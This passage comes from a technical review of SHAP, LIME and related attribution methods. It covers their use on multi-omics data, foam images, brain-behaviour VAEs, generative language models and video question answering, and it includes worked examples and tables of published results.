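To check whether the selected molecules were still useful, they trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the molecules with the highest SHAP scores, and did this for all three views. On the H1N1 data, the original networks separated infected from uninfected samples perfectly in every run. Forests trained on the top 10% of molecules also did well, but a quarter of them were imperfect with mean fusion and half were with concatenation.

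The H7N9 task was harder. The networks averaged an AUC of 0.71 with mean fusion and 0.76 with concatenation, over 16 runs each. Forests trained on the top 10% of molecules reached 0.75 and 0.71 respectively. So different selections can predict about equally well even when SHAP does not rank the molecules consistently, as one would expect if many molecules contain the same information.

Claborne and colleagues compared these forests with others trained on all the molecules. Forests trained on a random tenth of the molecules would be a stricter comparison, since in such redundant data they might do nearly as well as those trained on SHAP's selection. Claborne and colleagues mention an earlier study that included a comparison of this kind, in which Yap and colleagues classified tissues by gene activity. The genes with the highest SHAP scores gave better clusters than a random set or the full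 set.

Their clustering test was inconclusive. They clustered the samples using only the selected molecules and compared the clusters with the true classes by the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The score never exceeded 0.1, whatever share of the molecules they kept. The full data may not form clusters that match the classes, in which case no selection of molecules could have scored well.

### An unstable explainer or different networks

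DeepSHAP returns the same scores every time for a fixed network and fixed reference inputs, so the changes between training runs must come from the networks. This does not prove that the scores are accurate for each network, because DeepSHAP's approximation could be good for one and poor for another.

A researcher can separate these possibilities by training several networks and explaining each one several times. Suppose a protein's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across repeated KernelSHAP runs on one network, and 0.10 across single runs on different networks. Variances add, so differences between networks account for 0.10² − 0.03² = 0.0091 of the total variance of 0.0100, or 91%. Sampling more coalitions would remove at most the other 9%.

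The researcher can then alter the protein's value in each network and compare the changes in output. If the changes differ as much as the scores do, the networks use the protein differently. If every network responds similarly but the scores differ, the explainer is causing the difference. For DeepSHAP, a slow permutation estimate on a few samples would provide another check.

Even if the networks are to blame, a biologist who wants to know which proteins respond to influenza still has a ranking that depends on a random number. Claborne and colleagues recommend training many networks and looking at the distribution of each molecule's ranks. A molecule that always ranks near the top is a better candidate than one that ranked there once.

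### Gene scores before and after sources are joined

*CustOmics* (Benkirane, Michiels and colleagues, 2022) applies SHAP to a much larger problem. Its network combines three kinds of data from tumours: the number of copies of each gene, the gene's activity, and methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that can affect whether a gene is active. After cleaning, the methylation data cover 438,831 sites, compared with around 60,000 activity measurements and fewer than 20,000 copy numbers.

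CustOmics trains in two phases so that no one source dominates the others. In the first, a separate autoencoder learns a compact summary of each source. In the second, a central VAE combines the summaries while the separate autoencoders continue to train. Benkirane and colleagues adapted DeepSHAP to explain either the final prediction or a single latent variable. They ran it on each source's autoencoder after each phase and averaged the scores over similar samples. This gives each gene one score based on its source alone and another that takes the other sources into account.

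Benkirane and colleagues used this method to find genes that distinguish subtypes of breast cancer. The leading genes included TFF1, a known marker of the disease. This shows that the method can find a real signal, but strong markers are the easiest to find, so TFF1's presence is little evidence about the less familiar genes on the list. The researchers describe the explanation step as requiring a great deal of computation.

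The comparison between phases is harder to interpret. A gene may lose importance because another source contains the same information, or because the networks continued to train. Claborne and colleagues found that random differences in training alone can move a molecule from the top of a ranking to below the middle. Repeating both phases with many random seeds would show which changes are larger than this random variation, but it would take much more computation.

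The accuracy figures in *CustOmics* offer another way to compare the sources. Benkirane and colleagues trained the model on every combination of them to classify tumour types:

| Sources | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Copy number | 0.47 |
| Gene activity | 0.92 |
| Methylation | 0.68 |
| Copy number and gene activity | 0.93 |
| Copy number and methylation | 0.71 |
| Gene activity and methylation | 0.94 |
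| All three | 0.98 |

These are the values of seven coalitions. If the eighth, which has no data, counts as zero, the Shapley formula gives about 0.52 to gene activity, 0.29 to methylation and 0.18 to copy number. Using the accuracy of guessing instead of zero would be more realistic and would lower all three by the same amount. Each model saw only the sources in its coalition, so the calculation didn't require making up values for missing sources or combining data from different patients. Copy number gets 0.18, but adding it to the other two sources raises accuracy by only 0.04 because they already provide most of what it contributes alone. Like the remove-and-retrain test, this calculation measures the information in the data, not how one trained network uses it.

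### Five images of one foam

In *Explainable Deep Multi-View Methodology for HEDP Foam Quality Assessment*, Schneider, Tzdaka and colleagues (2023) ran LIME and SHAP on images of foam samples taken from several views. Physicists use these very light foams in experiments on matter at extreme energy densities, and an expert has to reject samples with cracks or holes. Each sample has five images, with top and bottom views from an optical microscope and profile views from a laser microscope. The expert looks for dark stains in the top and bottom views, then checks the profiles to confirm or rule out a defect.

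Schneider and colleagues compared four networks that differ in which images share a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. The best had one extractor for the top and bottom views and another for the profiles. It classified 84% of test samples correctly, compared with 78% for an earlier design with a single extractor. However, the test set contained only 19 samples, so the two designs differed by one correct answer (16 versus 15).

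These networks blend the features of all the images in a step called view pooling. Schneider and colleagues argue that this step loses the contribution of each image, so they explain the images separately. They freeze the trained extractors, train a new classifier for each view, and run LIME and SHAP on these one-view classifiers. In one example, LIME marked cracks in the profile images and empty areas in the top and bottom views.

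The explanations therefore describe classifiers that the physicists would not use. Suppose a stain means a defect only if the profile shows a hole beneath it, which happens in half of all stained samples. A classifier trained only on the top view will give every stained sample a defect probability of about 0.5. The full network might give one stained sample 0.95 and another 0.05, but the top-view explanation could be the same for both. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the one-view classifiers cannot classify samples correctly and that the marked areas show only where a network finds relevant features, not which class each area supports.

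View pooling still allows a black-box explanation of the full network, because LIME and KernelSHAP could treat the superpixels of all five images as one set of features. With 50 superpixels per image, that would be a manageable 250 features. But hiding a hole in the profile while leaving the stain above it creates a sample whose images contradict each other. This study is therefore evidence of a practical compromise, and does not show that LIME and SHAP cannot explain multi-view networks.

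### Selecting features during training

Researchers who can design their own network may not need a separate explainer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable deep learning methods for multiview learning*, built iDeepViewLearn, which selects features as it learns. It finds a small set of latent variables common to all views and trains one network per view to reconstruct that view from those variables. A penalty pushes the reconstruction of unhelpful features towards zero. The method treats the features with the largest reconstructed values, for example the top 10% in each view, as important.

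The method selects features within each view, so a view with thousands of columns cannot crowd out a small one. In the example with 100 copies, all the columns would be equally easy to reconstruct, and none would lose credit because of its duplicates. Users can also supply a network of known relationships, such as interactions between proteins, which makes the method more likely to select related features together.

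Wang and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including breast cancer data with gene activity and methylation. Its classification results were competitive with those of other leading methods, and they suggest it may be especially useful for small samples. But it measures importance more narrowly than SHAP does. A feature counts as important if it takes part in the pattern shared by the data sources, which may have little to do with the disease. The method also cannot explain an existing network or a single patient's prediction.

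### Digital avatars

Sometimes researchers want to know how two views of the data are related, rather than to explain a single prediction. A psychiatrist might ask which parts of the brain differ in children with higher anxiety scores. *Interpretable and integrative deep learning for discovering brain-behaviour associations* (Ambroise, Grigis et al., 2025) addresses this kind of question with a multi-view VAE, which learns brain-imaging and behavioural data together. To explain what the VAE has learned, the study uses "digital avatars", which are artificial brain measurements that the VAE generates for altered versions of real people.

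An earlier conference paper, *Multi-View Variational Autoencoders Allow for Interpretability Leveraging Digital Avatars*, describes the idea and applies it to the Healthy Brain Network (HBN) cohort, which includes children with mental-health problems. With the selection step that Ambroise and colleagues added, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the VAE on brain measurements and behavioural scores from the same people.
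2. Take one person's record and change a behavioural score.
3. Have the VAE generate the brain measurements that go with the new score. These are the avatar.
4. Repeat this for other values and people, and measure the association between the score and each brain region.
5. Use stability selection, which repeats an analysis on varied versions of the data and keeps only the findings that recur often enough.

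LIME and SHAP are awkward for this task because they would need a separate explanation for every brain measurement of every child. They would also combine one child's anxiety score with another child's attention score to score the behavioural features. An avatar shows how all the brain measurements change together in response to a single change in behaviour.

The last step also follows Claborne and colleagues' advice to look for findings that recur when the analysis is repeated. If a chance association appeared in 5% of independent runs, it would almost never appear in eight out of ten. But the runs share much of the same data, so repetition gives weaker protection against chance findings. Stability selection also cannot remove an error that affects every run. For example, if anxious children move more in the scanner and movement blurs the images, the resulting false association with anxiety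 will recur as reliably as a true one.

### Whether avatars escape the correlation problem

The decoder generates all the brain measurements at once, so they should fit together better than values from different people. But the correlations still affect which regions appear important. Suppose region 1 has a correlation of 0.5 with anxiety, and region 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with region 1 but no other connection to anxiety. Raising anxiety by one standard deviation then raises the expected value of region 1 by 0.5 standard deviations and that of region 2 by 0.45. An accurate VAE will reproduce both changes, so the avatars will link both regions to anxiety almost equally.

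That correctly answers how the brains of more anxious children differ on average. It does not show which region matters, just as a conditional Shapley value does not show which of two correlated features a model uses. It also does not predict how a child's brain would change if the child became more anxious, because changing a score in the software only reproduces differences between children that the VAE has learned.

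Unequal view sizes can cause trouble here too, depending on what the encoder receives. Take a simple model with one latent variable z, which follows a standard normal distribution. The behavioural score and each of 99 brain measurements equal z plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best estimate of z from n observed values is

(sum of the observed values) / (n + 1)

If the encoder receives only the score, raising the score by 1 raises the estimate of z by 1/2. If it also receives the child's 99 real brain measurements, the same change raises the estimate by only 1/101, and the avatar hardly differs from the original. The new score also doesn't match the original brain measurements. Leaving out those measurements avoids both problems, but the avatar then describes a typical brain for that score rather than this child's.

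Avatars therefore move much of the correlation problem into the generative model. This can be an improvement, because researchers can test that model directly. For instance, they can compare the avatar for a given score with the real brains of children who have that score and were not in the training data. Scans of the same children taken years apart would be a harder test, since they would show whether a child's brain changes with the score as the avatar does.

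## Explaining models that generate text, images or reconstructions

Anyone who applies LIME or SHAP to a model that generates text or images must first choose a single number to represent the output, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of the inputs. With text, hiding one word can also change what the other words mean, and a language model may give different answers to the same prompt.

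### Choosing a number

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The simplest number to explain is the probability of the next token. A user can also explain the log-probability of the original answer, which measures how likely the model would be to write that answer if the prompt were different, or the similarity between the original answer and the model's answer to the altered prompt.

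Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call such functions scalarizers. For an original answer y with ℓ tokens and an altered prompt x, their log-probability scalarizer is

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)

where the sum runs over the tokens. It requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas similarity requires only the text of the answers.

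In this example, the prompt is "Politely: is Pluto a planet?" and the model answers "Sorry, no." The features are "Politely" and "Pluto", and the other words are always present. The probabilities and the similarities of meaning in this table are invented. Word overlap is the cosine similarity between the answers' word counts.

| Words present | Answer | First token is "Sorry" | Whole answer is "Sorry, no" | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
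| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | Which one? | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "Politely" | Sorry, which one? | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| "Pluto" | No. | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| both | Sorry, no. | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley formula then gives these scores:

| Number explained | "Politely" | "Pluto" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the first token | 0.715 | 0.065 |
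| Log-probability of the whole answer | 3.16 | 5.02 |
| Word overlap | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.10 | 0.80 |

"Politely" matters most for the first token, while "Pluto" matters most for the answer as a whole. Log-probability also gives a lot of weight to changes between tiny probabilities. Adding "Politely" to a prompt without "Pluto" raises the answer's probability from 0.0002 to 0.007, which is a larger increase on a log scale than the rise from 0.045 to 0.72 when "Pluto" is present.

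Monteiro Paes and colleagues found similar disagreements in practice. For a network that summarises news articles, log-probability ranked the parts of an article noticeably differently from text-only scalarizers. Explanations generally did best when tested with the same scalarizer used to produce them. Those based on log-probability did well on all three measures tested, so the researchers recommend it where it is available. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's internal representations of their words. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, more people judged the BERTScore explanations to be faithful than the log-probability ones.

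### Several outputs at once

A user who wants to keep the Shapley axioms cannot avoid this choice by explaining all the tokens of an answer together. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved that any rule for several outputs that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity must give each output its own ordinary Shapley values. A rule that lets a feature's credit for one output depend on its effect on another must therefore break at least one of these axioms.

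The usual proof that the Shapley value is unique shows why the way players share one output never depends on the other outputs. Suppose three players earn the payoffs (6, 3) for two outputs if all three are present, and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives every other player (0, 0), and symmetry and efficiency give each of the three (2, 1). Any game with several outputs is a sum of simple games like this one, and by additivity, its scores are the sums of theirs.

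A 500-word prompt with a 300-token answer therefore has 150,000 scores. An image editor that follows a ten-word instruction and returns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 7.9 million. The extra outputs don't necessarily require extra model runs, because a single run on a fixed answer gives the probabilities of all 300 tokens. But so many scores are hard to read. By linearity, a user can add up the log-probability scores for the tokens in each sentence, which would leave 6,000 scores for a 12-sentence answer. This is consistent with the theorem, because each sentence's total log-probability is a single number.

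Scores for single tokens can also mislead because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If an answer begins "The Eiffel", the next token is very likely to be "Tower" whatever the prompt contained. The prompt's words then get almost no credit for "Tower", although they may be the reason the model mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

Networks that reconstruct their inputs, such as VAEs, raise a similar choice. Suppose an autoencoder copies every input perfectly and the user explains its squared reconstruction error. If the software compares each reconstruction with the altered input, the error is always zero, and so is every score. If it compares the reconstruction with the original input, each pixel's score is minus the squared difference between that pixel and its replacement value. This score depends only on the pixel and its replacement, so it gives no information about how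 the network works. To explain how a multi-view VAE relates two kinds of data, a user can change one input and examine the whole output, as in the work on digital avatars.

### Hidden words and random answers

Hiding a word can leave a prompt that asks for something else or makes no sense. Removing "not" from "Do not delete the files" reverses the request. If "delete" is removed instead, the model may ask what the user means, and the explanation attributes this change in output to "delete". In earlier experiments with BERT, the way a word was hidden affected a classifier's output, and with a generative model the whole answer can change.

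Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Invented scores for how positive a model finds the sentence show what happens to "never" and "fails":

| Words present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 1 |
| "never" | −2 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| both | 2 |

Each word lowers the score by 3 if it is added first and raises it by 4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. An additive explanation therefore gives both words mildly positive scores, and it predicts 1.5 for the sentence with only "fails", where the true score is −2. The positive meaning comes from the two words together, so separate scores for each word cannot express it.

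*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes Mohammadi's finding that words that seem to carry little information can disproportionately influence a language model's decisions, an effect Mohammadi named "token noise". A high score for "the" may therefore accurately describe the model, or it may reflect the damage that deleting "the" does to the sentence.

Randomly sampled answers introduce another error. Suppose a prompt has two words, a and b, and the similarity to the original answer is 1 with both words and 0 with neither. The software runs the model twice on the prompt with only a, once to calculate a's contribution and once to calculate b's. The two answers have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. When a is added first, it contributes 0.6, and b contributes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The contributions sum to 1.2 instead of 1, which violates efficiency.

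*llmSHAP* (2025) examines ways to handle randomness in a model's answers. If the software reuses one stored answer for each coalition, the scores satisfy the Shapley axioms and take less time to calculate, but users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition makes the scores more stable, but does not restore the efficiency axiom if the software draws new answers each time.

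Another solution is to choose one answer and explain its probability, which the model can calculate without sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this with seven prompts and eight language models, including GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1.2 billion parameters. In the tests with random sampling, the researchers prompted each model 500 times and explained its most frequent answer. This is reasonable for short answers, but 500 answers of 300 tokens might all be different.

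### Scoring the words of a prompt

TokenSHAP, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) introduced, works with any model that returns text. It takes the following steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Remove each word in turn and record the new answers.
3. Do the same for a random selection of other word combinations, if the budget allows.
4. Measure each answer's similarity to the original by the cosine between their word counts, with less weight on common words.
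5. Score each word by the average similarity of the answers with the word present minus the average with it absent.

TokenSHAP uses SHAP's coalitions without its weights. It scores each word by taking the average similarity when the word is included and subtracting the average when it is left out. Over all coalitions, this would give Banzhaf values, not Shapley values. Using only the combinations that leave out one word gives neither. Suppose a prompt has three words, and removing them one at a time gives similarities of 0.4, 1 and 1. Before TokenSHAP rescales the scores, the first word gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each of the others gets 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, although removing it changed nothing, which breaks the dummy axiom. The three scores also sum to zero, whatever the similarities are.

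Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, it gave the original words 0.033 more importance than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when a language model rated each word's importance, and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should give an average difference of zero, so about half of TokenSHAP's advantage could come from chance or from the design of the test. A random word can also change the answer, and a low score for it would then be wrong.

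They also compared the estimates with exact values. The estimates began to improve on the leave-one-out version when the software sampled about 40% of all combinations. For a 20-word prompt, that would mean generating more than 400,000 answers.

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar to reduce the number of coalitions. It builds a dependency tree, which usually has the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. To score a word, it considers only coalitions that combine any selection of words from one level of the tree with all the words from the levels above. The score is the average change in the next token's probability when the word joins a coalition.

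Suppose a ten-word sentence has 1, 3, 4 and 2 words on its four levels. A word on the third level can join 512 coalitions under the ordinary Shapley rule, but only 16 under SyntaxShap. Fewer coalitions split a phrase from the word it depends on. However, SyntaxShap does not satisfy efficiency, so the scores no longer add up to the prediction. A weighted version divides each word's score by its level, which builds in the assumption that words near the top matter more.

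Amara and colleagues tested the methods by keeping the highest-scoring half of the words and measuring how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens fell. A smaller drop is better. The results below are for Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the much smaller GPT-2.

| Method | Mistral, general statements | Mistral, short stories | GPT-2, general statements | GPT-2, short stories |
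| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.350 | 0.357 |

LIME did about as well as random scores on both GPT-2 and Mistral. Shapley value sampling worked well on GPT-2 but did worse than random on Mistral, while SyntaxShap was best on Mistral but not on GPT-2. An explanation method that works on one language model may therefore fail on another. These tests used single sentences and explained only one token, so they are weak evidence of how the methods perform on long answers.

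### Explaining sentences before words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for long inputs. It divides the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, scores the larger units first, and then splits only the most important ones into smaller units to score. With ten altered copies per unit, scoring every word in a 1,000-word article would take 10,000 model runs. If the article has 40 sentences of 25 words, scoring the sentences takes 400 runs. Splitting three of them into words leaves 37 sentences and 75 words to score, which takes another 1,120 runs.

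MExGen can use a version of either LIME or SHAP. C-LIME keeps LIME's weighted regression but hides only a few units at once, so its altered copies stay close to the original text. L-SHAP computes marginal contributions as SHAP does, but only over coalitions of neighbouring units. The number of model runs therefore grows linearly with the number of units, but L-SHAP can miss interactions between distant units, such as a question at the start of a document and a fact near the end.

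Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default for text, which gives every token in a cluster the same score. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured the total effect on the output, where higher values are better.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
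| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a wide margin only on DistilBart. Removing one unit at a time also beat PartitionSHAP on three of the five tasks, so dividing the text into sensible units may matter as much as the attribution formula.

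### A sparse linear model for long contexts

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method for identifying which sentences in a supplied text caused a model to write a particular statement. It deletes random sets of sentences, so that each has a 50% chance of being kept. For each shortened text, it calculates the probability p that the model would write the original statement and converts it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which a linear model can fit more naturally than a probability. It then fits a lasso regression to predict the log-odds from which sentences were kept, and each sentence's coefficient is its score.

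ContextCite keeps LIME's sparse linear model but drops its closeness kernel, and it does not guarantee that its scores satisfy the Shapley axioms. In one example, 32 shortened texts were enough to explain an answer based on 98 sentences. When there are fewer texts than sentences, the result depends on the lasso's tendency to produce a few large coefficients. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often the case.

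This approach also handles repeated information better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. A linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence a score of 2. A lasso fitted to duplicate data columns can keep one and drop the other, but that problem doesn't arise here because the software deletes the two sentences independently.

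Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers by Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 shortened texts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, semantic similarity and a gradient-based method. The gradient method scored each sentence by how much small changes to its internal representation affected the answer's log-probability. ContextCite also predicted well how deleting other random sets of sentences would change the answer's probability. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the text, it ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

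Deleting whole sentences also avoids much of the damage to grammar, although a later "she" or "this" may no longer refer to anything. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to individual tokens, and deleting those can leave a sentence ungrammatical.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out. One of its techniques is to calculate the scores on a smaller stand-in model. Smaller stand-ins gave scores less faithful to the model the user wanted to explain.

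*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed to calculate Shapley values for search engines that write answers from several sources. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The method then calculates Shapley values from these scores, without generating or scoring a new answer for each coalition. In tests with GPT-4.1 nano, it balanced accuracy and computation better than KernelSHAP. But a source can support a statement that the model wrote from memory, so the Shapley values do not show which sources caused the answer.

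### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

SPEX looks for groups of words that matter together, such as "never" and "fails". It rewrites the model's output as a Fourier sum, with one coefficient for every possible group of features. For two features, with each s equal to −1 if the word is present and 1 if it is absent, the sum is

f = F₀ + F₁s₁ + F₂s₂ + F₁₂s₁s₂

In the invented "never fails" example, F₀ and the single-word coefficients F₁ and F₂ are all −0.25. The coefficient for the pair, F₁₂, is 1.75, seven times as large in magnitude as either single-word coefficient, so the explanation shows the interaction directly.

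100 words can form about 75 million groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups have large coefficients, so it doesn't have to test each one. It chooses which words to hide so that the coefficients fall into bundles, and most bundles contain no more than one large coefficient. Planned changes to the hiding pattern then flip the sign of that coefficient depending on which words are in its group. SPEX identifies the group from the pattern of signs using an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to repair messages sent over noisy channels.

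Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, questions about several Wikipedia articles, and questions that require counting or arithmetic. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random words or sentences were missing. SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score features separately, and it worked with about 1,000 features. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary to answer the question.

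GPT-4o mini made a mistake on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the wording triggered the answer to the familiar puzzle.

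SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It builds on the observation that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on film reviews and image captions.

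Butler and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including passages of 256 to 512 words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso, which scores features separately, and it kept improving with more runs after the lasso had stopped. They also report an earlier finding that SHAP's R² can be below zero on such tests, meaning its scores predict the masked outputs worse than a constant average would.

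An additive model can have a negative R² even when SHAP has calculated the Shapley values correctly, because Shapley values divide the output at one input and do not minimise the error over random coalitions. For the model f = abc with all three features equal to 1, an additive model built from the exact Shapley values has an R² of −0.90 over the eight coalitions, while an ordinary linear regression has an R² of 0.43. But a user who expects the scores to predict what happens when words are missing would be badly misled.

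ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX are strong evidence that perturbation methods can scale to hundreds of inputs. Like LIME, they fit a simple model to altered inputs, and they succeed because a few sentences or interactions often account for most of an answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the effects are not sparse. This may happen when a model judges the tone of a long report, since hundreds of sentences each contribute a little. The accuracy tests for all three methods also use masked text, so they do not show whether the model handles that text as it would handle a natural prompt.

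### Reasoning models

Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, make it harder to choose which output to explain. Suppose a model writes "so the total is 42" at the end of its reasoning and then answers "42". If the software keeps the reasoning fixed and hides a number in the prompt, the probability of "42" will hardly change, and the prompt will appear irrelevant. If the model writes new reasoning for every altered prompt, the scores include the prompt's effect through the reasoning, but each run takes much longer and adds more randomness. *llmSHAP* suggests scoring the reasoning steps themselves. This would show which steps the answer depends on, but a second attribution would have to connect those steps to the prompt.

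### SMILE for text and edited images

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts a variant of LIME to language models and to image editors that follow written instructions. The method, gSMILE, removes or changes words in the prompt and runs the model on each altered version. It measures how much the output changes using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. As in LIME, it then fits a linear regression to score each word, giving more weight to the altered prompts closest in meaning to the original.

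Measuring changes in the output as a distance lets the same procedure handle text and images, but a distance doesn't show the direction of the change. If removing one word makes a picture brighter and removing another makes it darker by the same amount, both words can get the same score.

Dehghani applied gSMILE to language models including GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and to the image editors Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo. Given altered versions of the prompt "Transform the weather to make it snowing", Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snowy scenes when the prompt kept "snowing" and scenes without snow when it did not. A single word clearly determines the result in this example. The prompt has only seven words, and therefore 128 possible subsets, so it does not test the method on long inputs.

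The thesis measures the stability, consistency and fidelity of gSMILE's attributions, and compares the attribution scores with the words that should matter. It concludes that the attributions are robust and agree with human expectations. This agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a test on the model, because a model may rely on words that people consider irrelevant. Amara and colleagues found that faithful explanations do not always match human expectations.

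### Video frames and words

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) used Shapley values to study how models answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word, number or punctuation mark as a player. They hid a frame by setting all its pixels or features to zero, and a word by replacing it with blank space. They explained the model's raw score for the letter of the correct answer, which avoids having to compare generated texts. They estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 coalitions per question.

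They tested six models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. To measure how much the video, question and answer options contributed, they added up the absolute scores within each and divided by the total. The results for EgoSchema, a collection of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, were as follows:

| Model | Frames | Video share | Question share | Answer share | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
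| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video and rely heavily on the answer options. Without the video, several models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. Hiding the question made little difference, and LLaVA-Video's accuracy rose by 4 points, or two questions out of 50. The large share for the answer options partly reflects the task, though, because a person who saw only the letters A to E, with no text beside them, would also have to guess.

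The number of frames also affects the shares, because errors accumulate instead of cancelling when absolute values are added up. If 180 irrelevant frames each had an average absolute error of 0.01, on a scale where the largest score is 1, the errors would add 1.8 to the video's total. This would exaggerate the video's share, so it cannot explain why the share is low.

Pollard and Wray also compared the average absolute score per frame with the average per word. On this measure, video's share for VideoLLaMA3 was only 0.14. But neighbouring frames often show almost the same scene, and near-copies divide the credit between them. A video can therefore matter a great deal as a whole even if its average score per frame is low.

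When Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers, from 5 up to 20, video and question features contributed more and answer features contributed less. The model's balance between video and text therefore depends partly on the test.

Treating the video, question and answers as three players would have avoided the problem of unequal lengths. Pollard and Wray measured accuracy for five of the eight coalitions: everything visible, everything hidden, and each source hidden in turn. Measuring the other three, in which only one source is visible, would have given exact Shapley values for each source's contribution to accuracy.

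## How people read and use the explanations

A correct score can still do harm if the reader misunderstands it or gives it too much weight. Studies of how people use these scores have mostly involved small tabular datasets and models simpler than deep networks, so their results describe comparatively easy conditions.

### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether Shapley values help people make better decisions. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether individual cases were risks. The 3,735 reviews covered five datasets with 6 to 54 features each, on maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. The models were logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees.

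Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". For comparison, they reviewed some cases without an explanation. They recorded how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. All explanations had the same format, and only the rule for filling in absent features changed.

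| Source of the absent features | Correct decision | Clarity | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in the feature's range, with equal probability | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
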